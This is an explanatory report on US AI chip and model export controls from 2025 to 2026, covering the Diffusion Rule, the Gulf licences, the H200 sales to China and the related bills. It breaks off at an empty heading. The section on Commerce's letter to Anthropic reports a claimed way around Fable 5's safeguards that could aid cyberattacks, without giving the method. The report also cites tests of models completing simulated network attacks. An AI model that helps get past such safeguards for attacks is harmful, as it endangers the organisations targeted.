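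A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for universal status, which would let it build data centres in any country not under embargo. It could keep at most 25 percent of its AI compute outside the allied group and at most 7 percent in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. A company based in the middle group could apply for national status, which covered one country at a time and gave it the operator allowances in the table. Chips sent to approved operators did not count against the national cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

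In return, operators had to meet a long list of conditions set by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

| Area | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Physical | No windows in server areas; guards patrolling day and night, or intrusion alarms with a 15-minute response; procedures to prevent the seizure of chips |
| Cyber | The controls behind FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services; usage logs; a yearly certification by an accredited outside assessor |
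| Personnel | Vetting of everyone with unescorted access; no one who had worked for the government or armed forces of an embargoed country; a programme to detect insider threats |
| Supply chain | A documented chain of custody for every shipment; reports of theft or tampering within 30 days; no dependence on Chinese AI chips or advanced networking equipment |
| Ownership | No Chinese control or influence; disclosure of all but very small Chinese shareholdings; no ties to Chinese military or intelligence bodies |
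| Model weights | Storage on dedicated devices; limits on how fast data can leave through any connection |

The condition on model weights shows how detailed the standard was. If a connection's outbound speed would let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, reviewed interface, such as one that takes prompts and returns answers. At 63 kilobytes a second, someone could copy a model with a trillion one-byte weights in six months, or about 15.8 million seconds. Sending text to one user takes well under a kilobyte a second, so the limit would have had little effect on a single customer's chat, but it would have kept engineers from moving large files in and out freely.

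The owner of the chips had to apply and would have paid for the guards, assessors, vetting and separate storage, though it could have passed some of the cost on to customers. An operator had reason to pay as long as compliance cost less than it could earn from the additional chips. That incentive was strong in the middle group, where an approved operator could eventually install more than six times as much compute as the ordinary cap allowed a whole country. Many of the costs are about the same for a building with 10,000 chips as for one with 50,000, which favoured large operators.

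BIS could withdraw the status of an operator that broke the conditions, either in one country or worldwide, so operators would have had a reason to keep complying after the first delivery. Operators also had to account for their chips twice a year. But the physical, cyber and personnel standards were not due to take effect until January 2026, eight months after BIS stopped enforcing the rule. The rule therefore never tested whether companies could meet those standards or whether BIS could check that they had.

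The conditions rewarded only some kinds of protection. They would have made it harder to steal weights or divert chips, and they barred operators from helping with censorship or unlawful surveillance. They did not require anyone to test models for dangerous behaviour or make them more reliable. They also did little to protect weights kept in the United States, where most leading American developers train their models, because an export rule applies when something leaves the country or reaches a foreign person.

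### Who would have gained

Large American cloud companies had the simplest route to foreign markets. A single approval let them enter multiple countries, as long as they notified BIS of each new site. Their allowance also grew with their size because it was a percentage of their total compute. A company with the equivalent of 2 million H100s could have placed 140,000 in one middle-group country, while a French competitor with 20,000 could have placed 1,400.

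Local operators in the middle group could also import chips. Their allowance of 320,000 H100s in 2027 was larger than the 7 percent share of any company with fewer than about 4.6 million H100s in total. But they needed a separate approval for each country, and BIS's conditions included an agreement between their government and the US government. They also had to give BIS lists of their customers and explain how they would prove that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. BIS did not ask universal operators for customer lists, so a bank or ministry that wanted to keep its suppliers private would have had a reason to choose an American cloud company over a local one.

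American companies nevertheless disliked the rule. According to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, Nvidia and AMD, which would have lost sales to the caps, argued that it could push countries towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the rule sent 120 nations the message that "they couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI. Microsoft was well placed to win universal status, but it also sells cloud services to those nations, and the rule would still have limited where it could build. The European Commission objected that the rule put many countries in a second tier and said all EU members should be able to buy chips without limits.

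The warning about Chinese suppliers was plausible in the long run. A data centre takes years to plan and equip, and BIS set no figures for the years after 2027. A government that did not know how much compute it would be allowed in 2028 had reason to keep a second supplier available. The security conditions made this harder, because an approved operator had to give up all Chinese AI chips. But a government could still have asked one company to seek American approval and another to buy from Huawei.

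However, Huawei made too few chips to supply many countries besides China, so in the short run the caps would probably have cost Nvidia more in delayed and cancelled orders than in orders lost to Huawei.

### From one rule to separate deals

On 13 May 2025, the week of President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The department also promised a replacement. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that it issued its warning against using Huawei's Ascend chips at the same time. Middle-group countries were thus freed from the American caps just as Washington tried to keep them from using the main alternative supplier.

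For 18 months, BIS did not enforce the Diffusion Rule but left it in the federal regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO, the auditing office of Congress, to examine the announcement. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO decided that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. BIS had not submitted the order.

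The administration dealt with the Gulf states individually. It licensed Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chip designer, to supply Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that the licences required each country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own.

Under such a term, a country that wanted a $10 billion data centre had to invest another $10 billion in American projects. The real cost of that investment is lower, since the investor owns the assets and may earn a return on them. But it adds capacity in the United States and does nothing to protect the chips in the Gulf. A buyer with plenty of capital but weak security would find the investment term easier to meet than the Diffusion Rule's security standard, while a well-run operator with little capital would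 find it harder.

Individual export licences are confidential, so other companies cannot read whatever security terms the Gulf licences contain. The best public guide to the administration's thinking is a draft rule that it circulated in early 2026 and withdrew in March. The department was considering turning its approach to the Gulf licences into a general system. Tom's Hardware describes three levels, measured in Nvidia's GB300 chips:

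| Size of purchase | Terms in the 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 chips | Fast approval |
| Medium-sized clusters | Advance permission to apply, disclosure of the operator's business and use of the chips, on-site inspections by US officials |
| 200,000 chips or more for one organisation in one country | Negotiations between governments, national security assurances, investment in American AI infrastructure |

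If a GB300 has about the same TPP as a B300, the draft's first limit was roughly twice the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders. The top level began at the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, more than twice the earlier rule's ceiling for a national operator. The draft therefore allowed much larger projects, provided that the US government approved each one.

On-site inspections would have been a strong security measure. The Diffusion Rule also let BIS inspect records on site, but it relied mainly on outside assessors and operators' own reports. Inspectors can confirm that chips are where they should be, but they cannot easily tell an operator in advance how to guard model weights, vet engineers or limit the data leaving a server. The Diffusion Rule spelled out all of these requirements, so an operator could estimate the cost of compliance and start work before applying. Under negotiated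 terms, an operator would have had less reason to spend on security until it knew what the US government would ask for, and it might have had more success by offering a larger investment.

Negotiated terms have advantages too. Officials can demand more from a risky operator and less from a safe one, and they can change the terms as threats change. They can also trade chips for concessions on other issues. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* expected new restrictions to give the United States leverage in trade talks. But when security is one of several things being negotiated, officials can give it up to get something else.

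When the US withdrew the draft rule, the Biden framework was left without a general replacement. Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* reports that the Commerce Department had called that framework "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous", but the draft would also have required American approval for chip exports anywhere in the world.

Meanwhile, the government had begun to promote exports directly. In October 2025 the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump had ordered in July. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the programme is meant to select and promote "full-stack" packages of American AI, which combine the chips with the models and other products needed to use them. Critics of the caps had feared that countries unable to count on American supply would turn to China, and the programme addresses that fear.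 A customer that buys its chips, software and models together also finds it harder to change suppliers later, which benefits every American company in the package.

In November 2026, BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule as part of its new rule on remote access. BIS wrote in the new rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

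### Controls on model weights

The Diffusion Rule also required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. The requirement covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about 27 times as many as were used to train DeepSeek-V3. Companies based in the United States or an allied country could generally move controlled weights among themselves without a licence. They could also store them in a middle-group country if the building met the physical, cyber and personnel security standards. BIS would, by default, refuse licences to everyone else.

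Some of these weights would be produced abroad. If a company trained a model in Abu Dhabi on American chips, BIS treated the weights like goods made in a foreign factory with American machines, so moving them required American permission. This gave BIS a say over models that foreigners made in their own countries, and it gave foreign developers a reason to want chips with no American technology in them.

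The rule did not restrict open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight one, because BIS saw no point in guarding weights when anyone could download a model as good. A strong open release by a Chinese company such as DeepSeek could therefore have freed American developers from the control. A developer that found the security standards too expensive could also escape them by publishing its weights, which left the weights with no protection.

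### The letter to Anthropic

The Commerce Department went much further in its June 2026 controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched the models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either. Fortune (2026) reports that the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut both models down for everyone.

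| | Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Letter to Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model over the internet | Not controlled | Treated as an export |
| Allied countries | Mostly exempt | Included |
| Developer's permanent foreign staff | Exempt at American and allied companies | Included at first |
| Notice | Published, with 120 days to comply | Private letter, effective at once |

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the department's two main legal claims novel: that an AI model is itself a controlled item, and that giving someone access to it counts as an export. The department's letter relied partly on a power to control emerging technologies and partly on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence.

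The reasons for the letter are disputed. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon had told officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also develops competing models. Anthropic, which was losing sales, said that the problem was narrow and that the same method worked on models already on the market. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That report relies on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the concern with the company.

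On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), ending the episode after 18 days.

Developers now have a reason to find and fix weaknesses before they release a model, since they could lose their whole market over a single reported flaw. They also have a reason to keep flaws quiet, and their competitors have a reason to report them. The letter set no published standard that a developer could meet in advance, so the safest course is to consult the government early. Mondaq reports that on 26 June another developer said it had shown the government its new models before launch and, at the government's request, released them first to a small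 group of partners. Early consultation can improve security if officials test the models well, but it also gives an advantage to companies with good connections in Washington.

Businesses and government users in allied countries had no part in the dispute. They lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). An ally that has bought American chips can keep running them if Washington stops further sales, but it can lose access to a model on an American server the same day. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that allies should negotiate guarantees of access, run more AI on their own hardware and keep open-weight models in reserve. Nvidia would gain if allies followed that advice, because countries need chips to run their own models.

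Chinese developers could gain too, since they now lead in open-weight models. As with the chip caps, a measure meant to keep American technology from adversaries gives friendly countries a reason to prepare to use Chinese models instead. For now those models are weaker. In a test by British and American government institutes that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Woodward and Rogoyski also think losing access is mostly a future danger, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings that organisations can fix without a leading AI model.

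## The H20 and H200 decisions: selling China older or weaker chips

After dropping the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration negotiated chip sales country by country, soon including China. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and agreed in December to license the much faster H200 in return for a quarter of the proceeds. By May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, but few were delivered, mainly because the Chinese government withheld import permission.

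### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the administration reportedly shelved its plan to restrict the H20 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club, but BIS imposed the licence requirement later that month. In July, days after Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. AMD got similar news about its MI308. Asia Financial's *China Scrambles for Nvidia's H20 Chips as Trump 'Reverses' Curbs* describes the reversal as Washington's first retreat in three years of controls on AI chips.

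Huang had agreed to give the government 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China. But in late August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that Washington had not published a regulation making this a requirement (Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates*, 2025). She expected $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 sales that quarter if restrictions eased. The Chinese government reportedly banned the chip as a security risk, and Nvidia reportedly stopped making it. In November, Huang said that large orders had "never materialised", which he blamed on geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors (Computer Weekly's *Nvidia prepares for exponential growth in AI inference*).

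On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25 percent. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia told Chinese clients it hoped to send the first 40,000 to 80,000 chips from existing stock by mid-February, as Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025) reports. On 13 January 2026, BIS issued the rule that put the policy into effect.

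### The conditions and the 25 percent charge

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set limits on speed, memory bandwidth and volume. It also required a seller to certify that its exports would not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users, and to confirm that no military user would receive the chips or rent time on them.

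The buyer had to describe its physical security and how it screened its own customers. If the buyer rented out the chips, the seller had to give BIS a list of any users from China, Russia and six other places. A cloud company needed BIS's approval to give model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. These conditions concern who uses the chips, and none covers how a buyer tests its models for dangerous behaviour.

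The independent American laboratory that must test each shipment may check only a sample. BIS also limited case-by-case review to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. It kept the presumption of denial for chips sent from other countries and for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Alibaba could therefore hope for a licence for a data centre in Hangzhou but not for one in Singapore, which American officials could inspect more easily.

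The requirement to ship from the United States also made the 25 percent charge possible. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration taxed the chips as imports. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains the route. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. Nvidia brings them to the United States for testing, pays a tariff of 25 percent of their customs value, and then exports them to China. Trump ordered the tariff the day after BIS issued its rule.

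Only the H200 and AMD's MI325X fall under both the rule and the tariff. The rule would also allow sales of less powerful chips such as the H100, but the government would collect nothing on those sales, and CNAS assumes officials will not approve them.

### The argument for selling

The Bureau of Industry and Security said the change was necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump said sales would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips. He also promised benefits for jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

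Huang, whose company would earn most of the money from these sales, has made the fullest case for them. He points out that China has about half the world's AI researchers and the second-largest market for computing. If those researchers write their software for Nvidia's chips, he argues, it will run best on American hardware wherever people use it. In his view, the sales would also take orders from Huawei and give Nvidia profits to spend on designing better chips for everyone.

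Each of these effects depends on large sales over several years. A developer that receives one shipment of H200s and doubts it will get another has good reason to keep adapting its code to Huawei's chips. Sales would also take few orders away from Huawei as long as Huawei can sell nearly everything it makes.

### The argument against selling

Opponents of the sales say compute is what China lacks most. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a think tank that favours tighter controls, told Congress that chips are "the central bottleneck". Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, said H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip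 sales to China*, 2026).

CNAS estimated that the volume cap would let China buy the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. That is nearly as much compute as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, and CNAS assumed that 85 percent had gone to American customers. The cap is half of those American sales, or 850,000 H200s, and AMD's chips make up the rest of the estimate.

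CNAS put this at roughly twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026. Its figure for Chinese production, the equivalent of 390,000 H200s, now looks low. Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's 2026 output alone at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, and the H100 and H200 have the same processing speed. On that estimate, full sales would have doubled China's new supply rather than tripled it.

Many of the conditions would also be hard to enforce. Once chips are in China, a buyer can pass them on, and a military user can rent them remotely. BIS relies on companies such as Alibaba to screen and report these users, but Chinese law requires companies to assist the armed forces and security services. A ban on military buyers also misses much of the military's AI work. CNAS cites a Georgetown University study which found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won several AI contracts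 from the Chinese army were civilian firms reporting no state ownership.

The promise not to reduce American supply is also doubtful. The H200 uses the same TSMC production process and packaging as Nvidia's better Blackwell chips, and TSMC's chief executive had said that advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. A seller could hardly make more H200s for China without making fewer of other chips. It could honestly certify sales of chips it already had in stock, but those would run out. The condition protects only American customers, so a shipment to China could still delay one to Japan or Germany.

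CNAS concedes that a fixed number of H200s will matter less over time if American compute keeps roughly tripling each year. It worries more about the precedent, since chipmakers can use each approval to argue for selling the next generation.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions the premise, shared by both sides, that chips alone will decide who leads in AI. It argues that better algorithms and the spread of AI through the economy increasingly matter too. If so, selling H200s is less dangerous than CNAS believes and brings less influence than Huang claims.

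### Approved, shipped and delivered

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish the normally confidential licence records for these chips. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that BIS had approved 879,868 by 11 May, across 21 applications.

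Shipments are less well documented. Outlook India reports that none of the approved chips had arrived by May, and CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* relies on unnamed sources for what happened afterwards.

| Stage | Chips | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 | The Straits Times |
| Approved by BIS | 879,868 | By 11 May 2026 | Freedom Bunker |
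| Delivered | None | By May 2026 | Outlook India |
| Delivered | "Very few" | By July 2026 | Outlook India |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | November 2026 | CNA |
| Obtained by several large internet companies | About 10,000 each | Months before November 2026 | CNA |

BIS approved about a quarter of what the companies requested. The approved total was very close to CNAS's estimate of the volume cap, so the cap may have determined the total more than any judgment about individual buyers did. The match could also be a coincidence, because CNAS had to guess how many H200s Nvidia had sold in the United States.

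Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it links to the Chinese military, and together they account for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing". The approvals did not necessarily break the January rule, however. BIS bans sales to military users under its own definition, which is separate from the Pentagon's list. Two agencies of the same government thus applied different tests to the same companies. (Some applications also named suspected front companies.)

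FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) reports that Kessler confirmed to Congress on 14 July that the first deliveries had taken place, and said there had been "very few shipments" compared with the number of licences. The main obstacle was in Beijing. Even before BIS issued its rule, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). Chinese customs officers had reportedly told shipping agents that the chip could not enter, while other officials discussed exceptions for universities and research. China never published a formal ban. CNAS notes that China had restricted fertiliser exports in the same informal way in 2021, which let officials tighten or loosen the limits at any time.

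In July, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted the companies to run the models on Chinese chips. Under that plan, China would import American chips for the work that Huawei's chips do worst and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. Trump had hoped that sales would take demand away from Chinese chipmakers, but Beijing could block any sales that would do so.

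The price of H200s suggests that Chinese companies wanted far more of them. CNA reports that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, including its share of the server. These prices support the claim that compute is scarce in China, and suggest that many customers were kept away from Nvidia by Beijing's import limits rather than by the quality of Huawei's chips.

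On 17 November, Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping the H200 and its other licensed Hopper-generation chips to China. The day before, BIS had announced new restrictions on rented computing power. Nvidia was also under heavy scrutiny over Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer suspected of diverting chips to China. A researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out that China had largely refused the chips anyway (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)).

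Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the three months to 25 October. This covers all licensed Hopper products, not only the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. At about $37,500 per chip, roughly what a server cost per H200 a year earlier, $2.4 billion would pay for 64,000 chips. That is consistent with several companies receiving 10,000 each, but hard to reconcile with the estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, since Nvidia would have received only $4,000 per chip even if all the revenue came from them. Nvidia may still have owned most of those chips, or the estimate may be too high.

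### What losing China has cost Nvidia

So far, lost Chinese sales have had little visible effect on Nvidia's growth. In the quarter from May to July 2025, when H20 sales were largely blocked, its revenue rose 56 percent to $46.7 billion. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* notes that the $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 were about 2 percent of revenue. Total revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, and profit reached $65.3 billion. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China.

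A company with profits on that scale does not need Chinese customers to pay for its research, at least for now. The future cost could be greater. Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion and expected it to grow by half each year. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November 2026 rule on remote access could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year. Kress replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because customers were already waiting for the chips.

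Both could be right, but under different conditions. As long as Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand, it can sell a chip meant for a Chinese company to another buyer. If supply catches up, each lost Chinese customer becomes a lost sale. A smaller chipmaker without a queue of buyers would lose sales sooner, so Nvidia's results are a poor guide to the cost for the whole industry.

Nvidia can also sell China less powerful products that comply with the export rules. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of one such product, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics card. At list prices, the orders are worth over $35 billion, almost 15 times the licensed Hopper sales in the last quarter before the halt.

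### A government that earns from each sale

The 25 percent charge gives the government a financial interest in approving licences, because it collects nothing when it refuses one. Former officials quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* object to trading national security decisions for revenue. The service suggests that Congress examine whether the government has the authority to take such payments.

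The evidence is mixed on whether the money has influenced decisions. BIS approved only a quarter of the chips requested, and the administration refused to license Blackwell chips for China, which would have brought in more per chip. Tariff revenue goes to the Treasury, not BIS, so licensing officers gain nothing from it. The pressure is more likely to come from the president, who has a reason to want the sales because he has promised taxpayers a share of them.

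An export charge could be useful if it equalled the harm to national security that a chip's price leaves out. But the H200 charge is the same whether the buyer is a hospital or a company on the Pentagon's list. If Nvidia passes the cost on, the charge also makes American chips more expensive than Huawei's, which works against the aim of drawing customers away from Huawei.

### American buyers who want to go first

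American AI developers and cloud companies compete with Chinese buyers for the same chips, so they have a commercial reason to support limits on exports. Congress considered turning that interest into a rule with the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act. Mondaq lists what a chipmaker would have had to certify before exporting an advanced chip:

- It had offered American customers the chips first.
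- It had no backlog of American orders, and the export would not create one.
- It was not giving the foreign buyer a better price or better terms.
- The buyer would not use the chips to compete with American companies outside its own country.

The last condition protects American cloud and AI companies from foreign competition, whatever its effect on security. The others would have helped start-ups most, as they have less influence over suppliers than the largest cloud companies do. The GAIN AI Act would have made exports to China depend on American demand for the chips, so it would have worked almost like a ban in a shortage and restricted very little in a glut. Opponents argued that it would push friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers and that fears of an American shortage were exaggerated.

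The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, with White House support, and Congress left it out of the final law. Senator Jim Banks, its sponsor, later accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to defeat it. About a month after Congress dropped the Act, BIS included a weaker version in the January 2026 rule, which requires sellers to certify that exports will not delay American orders but does not give Americans the first chance to buy.

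Huang now supports the principle that America should always get the most advanced chips first and in greater numbers than any other country. He said so in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. When Banks asked why Nvidia had fought a bill with that aim, Huang said he did not know its details.

### Chips and rare earths in trade talks

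The United States and China each control exports that the other has trouble replacing. China's rare-earth controls gave it a way to respond to American chip controls, and both governments have since used their restrictions in bargaining. In July 2025, China relaxed its rare-earth controls as Washington agreed to license the H20 again. In November, both sides suspended some restrictions, and Washington suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year. Trump approved H200 sales to China in December, after meeting President Xi, but what China gave in return is less clear.

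American officials had previously refused to negotiate over export controls, according to the Congressional Research Service. Once they began negotiating, both governments had a reason to introduce restrictions they might later trade away. American companies that use rare earths also gained a reason to oppose new chip controls, because China's response could hurt them.

By keeping most H200s out, Beijing made it harder for Washington to demand much in return for allowing their export, because a concession is worth less if the other side won't use it. CNAS thought the uncertainty over imports preserved China's leverage before a Trump–Xi summit planned for April 2026. It also kept demand for Huawei's chips growing. After BIS issued its rule on remote access in November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures but did not name any. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later.

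Chatham House argues that Washington's policy shifts leave the allies that help make the chips (the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan) unsure what to build or whom they may supply.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act and the defence bill

The AI OVERWATCH Act would take part of the decision away from the president. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, less than two weeks after Trump's H200 announcement. As introduced, the bill covered chips at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Kasanmascheff writes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that BIS would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain sales, and that Congress could block a licence with a joint resolution. Mast modelled this process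 on Congress's review of arms sales.

Congress could rarely use a joint resolution to stop a sale the president wanted, because the resolution would need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. The notice requirement might matter more. In 2026, lawmakers had to wait until November to publish approvals that BIS had granted by May. With 30 days' notice, they could have questioned the sales to Tencent and Alibaba before BIS approved them.

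The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The bill included a second, higher threshold above which sales to China would be banned. Gregory Meeks, the committee's leading Democrat, said this threshold would stop sales of Blackwell chips for at least two years, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. He would have preferred to ban the H200 too, but the bill left it open to licensing. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), the bill would also write important security conditions from the January rule into law, so that BIS could not drop them on its own.

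Sacks opposed the bill because it would limit the president's flexibility in dealing with China. Darrell Issa, a Republican on the committee, warned that "Congress is not a good regulator" and wanted its review to come early in the licensing process to avoid delaying chip production. Nvidia and AMD, which would both lose sales under the bill, reportedly asked the administration in September to help strip or change the provisions, arguing that overly broad limits would speed up Chinese chip development (Asianet Newsable, *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*).

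A draft that Mast offered as an amendment in June (House Rules Committee, 2026) exempted chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, much as BIS does. If the final law keeps that wording, Nvidia will have a reason to sell China more graphics cards.

As of 4 December 2026, the AI OVERWATCH Act was not yet law. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, along with the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, but the version the House passed had no comparable provisions. Eastland reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last congressional leader to agree to include all three in the final text. The negotiators had not released that text, which both chambers still had to pass and Trump had to sign. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three measures had a good chance of becoming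 law.

Accounts of the final ban on advanced chips differ. Eastland describes a ban on sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, whereas *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent ban on selling or renting the most advanced chips to China. A temporary ban would give Nvidia a reason to keep a Chinese version of Blackwell ready and to lobby for its release when the ban ended, while a permanent one would give it more reason to look for customers elsewhere. The White House had helped write the provisions on overseas data centres but, according to The Korea Times, had not endorsed the bills by mid-November. Trump has repeatedly said he does not want China to buy Blackwell chips.

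## Megaspeed, chip smuggling and rented computing power

The high price of an H200 in China gives dealers abroad a reason to supply chips without a licence. It also gives Chinese companies a reason to rent chips in other countries, which much of the industry considered legal until November 2026. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is central to the American argument about both practices. It rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, and US authorities suspect it also sent some to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

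### The smuggler's calculation

Export controls make AI chips scarce in China, and scarcity raises their price there. A dealer elsewhere can sell a chip to a lawful customer at the ordinary price or divert it to China for more. For a dealer who cares only about money, diversion pays if

**(1 − p) × extra profit > p × loss if caught**

where p is the chance of getting caught. The numbers in the table are invented. The dealer pays $300,000 for a server with eight chips and could resell it lawfully for about the same. If the authorities catch the dealer, they seize the server and impose a fine.

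| Illustrative case | Price in China | Extra profit | Loss if caught | Diversion pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild shortage, $300,000 fine | $450,000 | $150,000 | $600,000 | 20% |
| Severe shortage, $300,000 fine | $900,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 | 50% |
| Severe shortage, $900,000 fine | $900,000 | $600,000 | $1,200,000 | 33% |

Even with the fine tripled, the dealer would accept a higher risk than before the price rose. The $900,000 price is realistic, since CNA found sellers in mainland China asking about that much for an eight-chip H200 server in October 2026. Beijing has kept out most of the H200s that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licensed, so its import limits, like Washington's export controls, raise prices and help smugglers.

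Penalties deter some dealers more than others. A company with a large lawful business could lose its future supply of chips, which may be worth far more than one shipment. A shell company set up for a single deal doesn't face that loss, so checks before the sale matter more than fines afterwards. Prison is a stronger threat, but only if the people responsible are in a country that will arrest them.

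### How many chips get through

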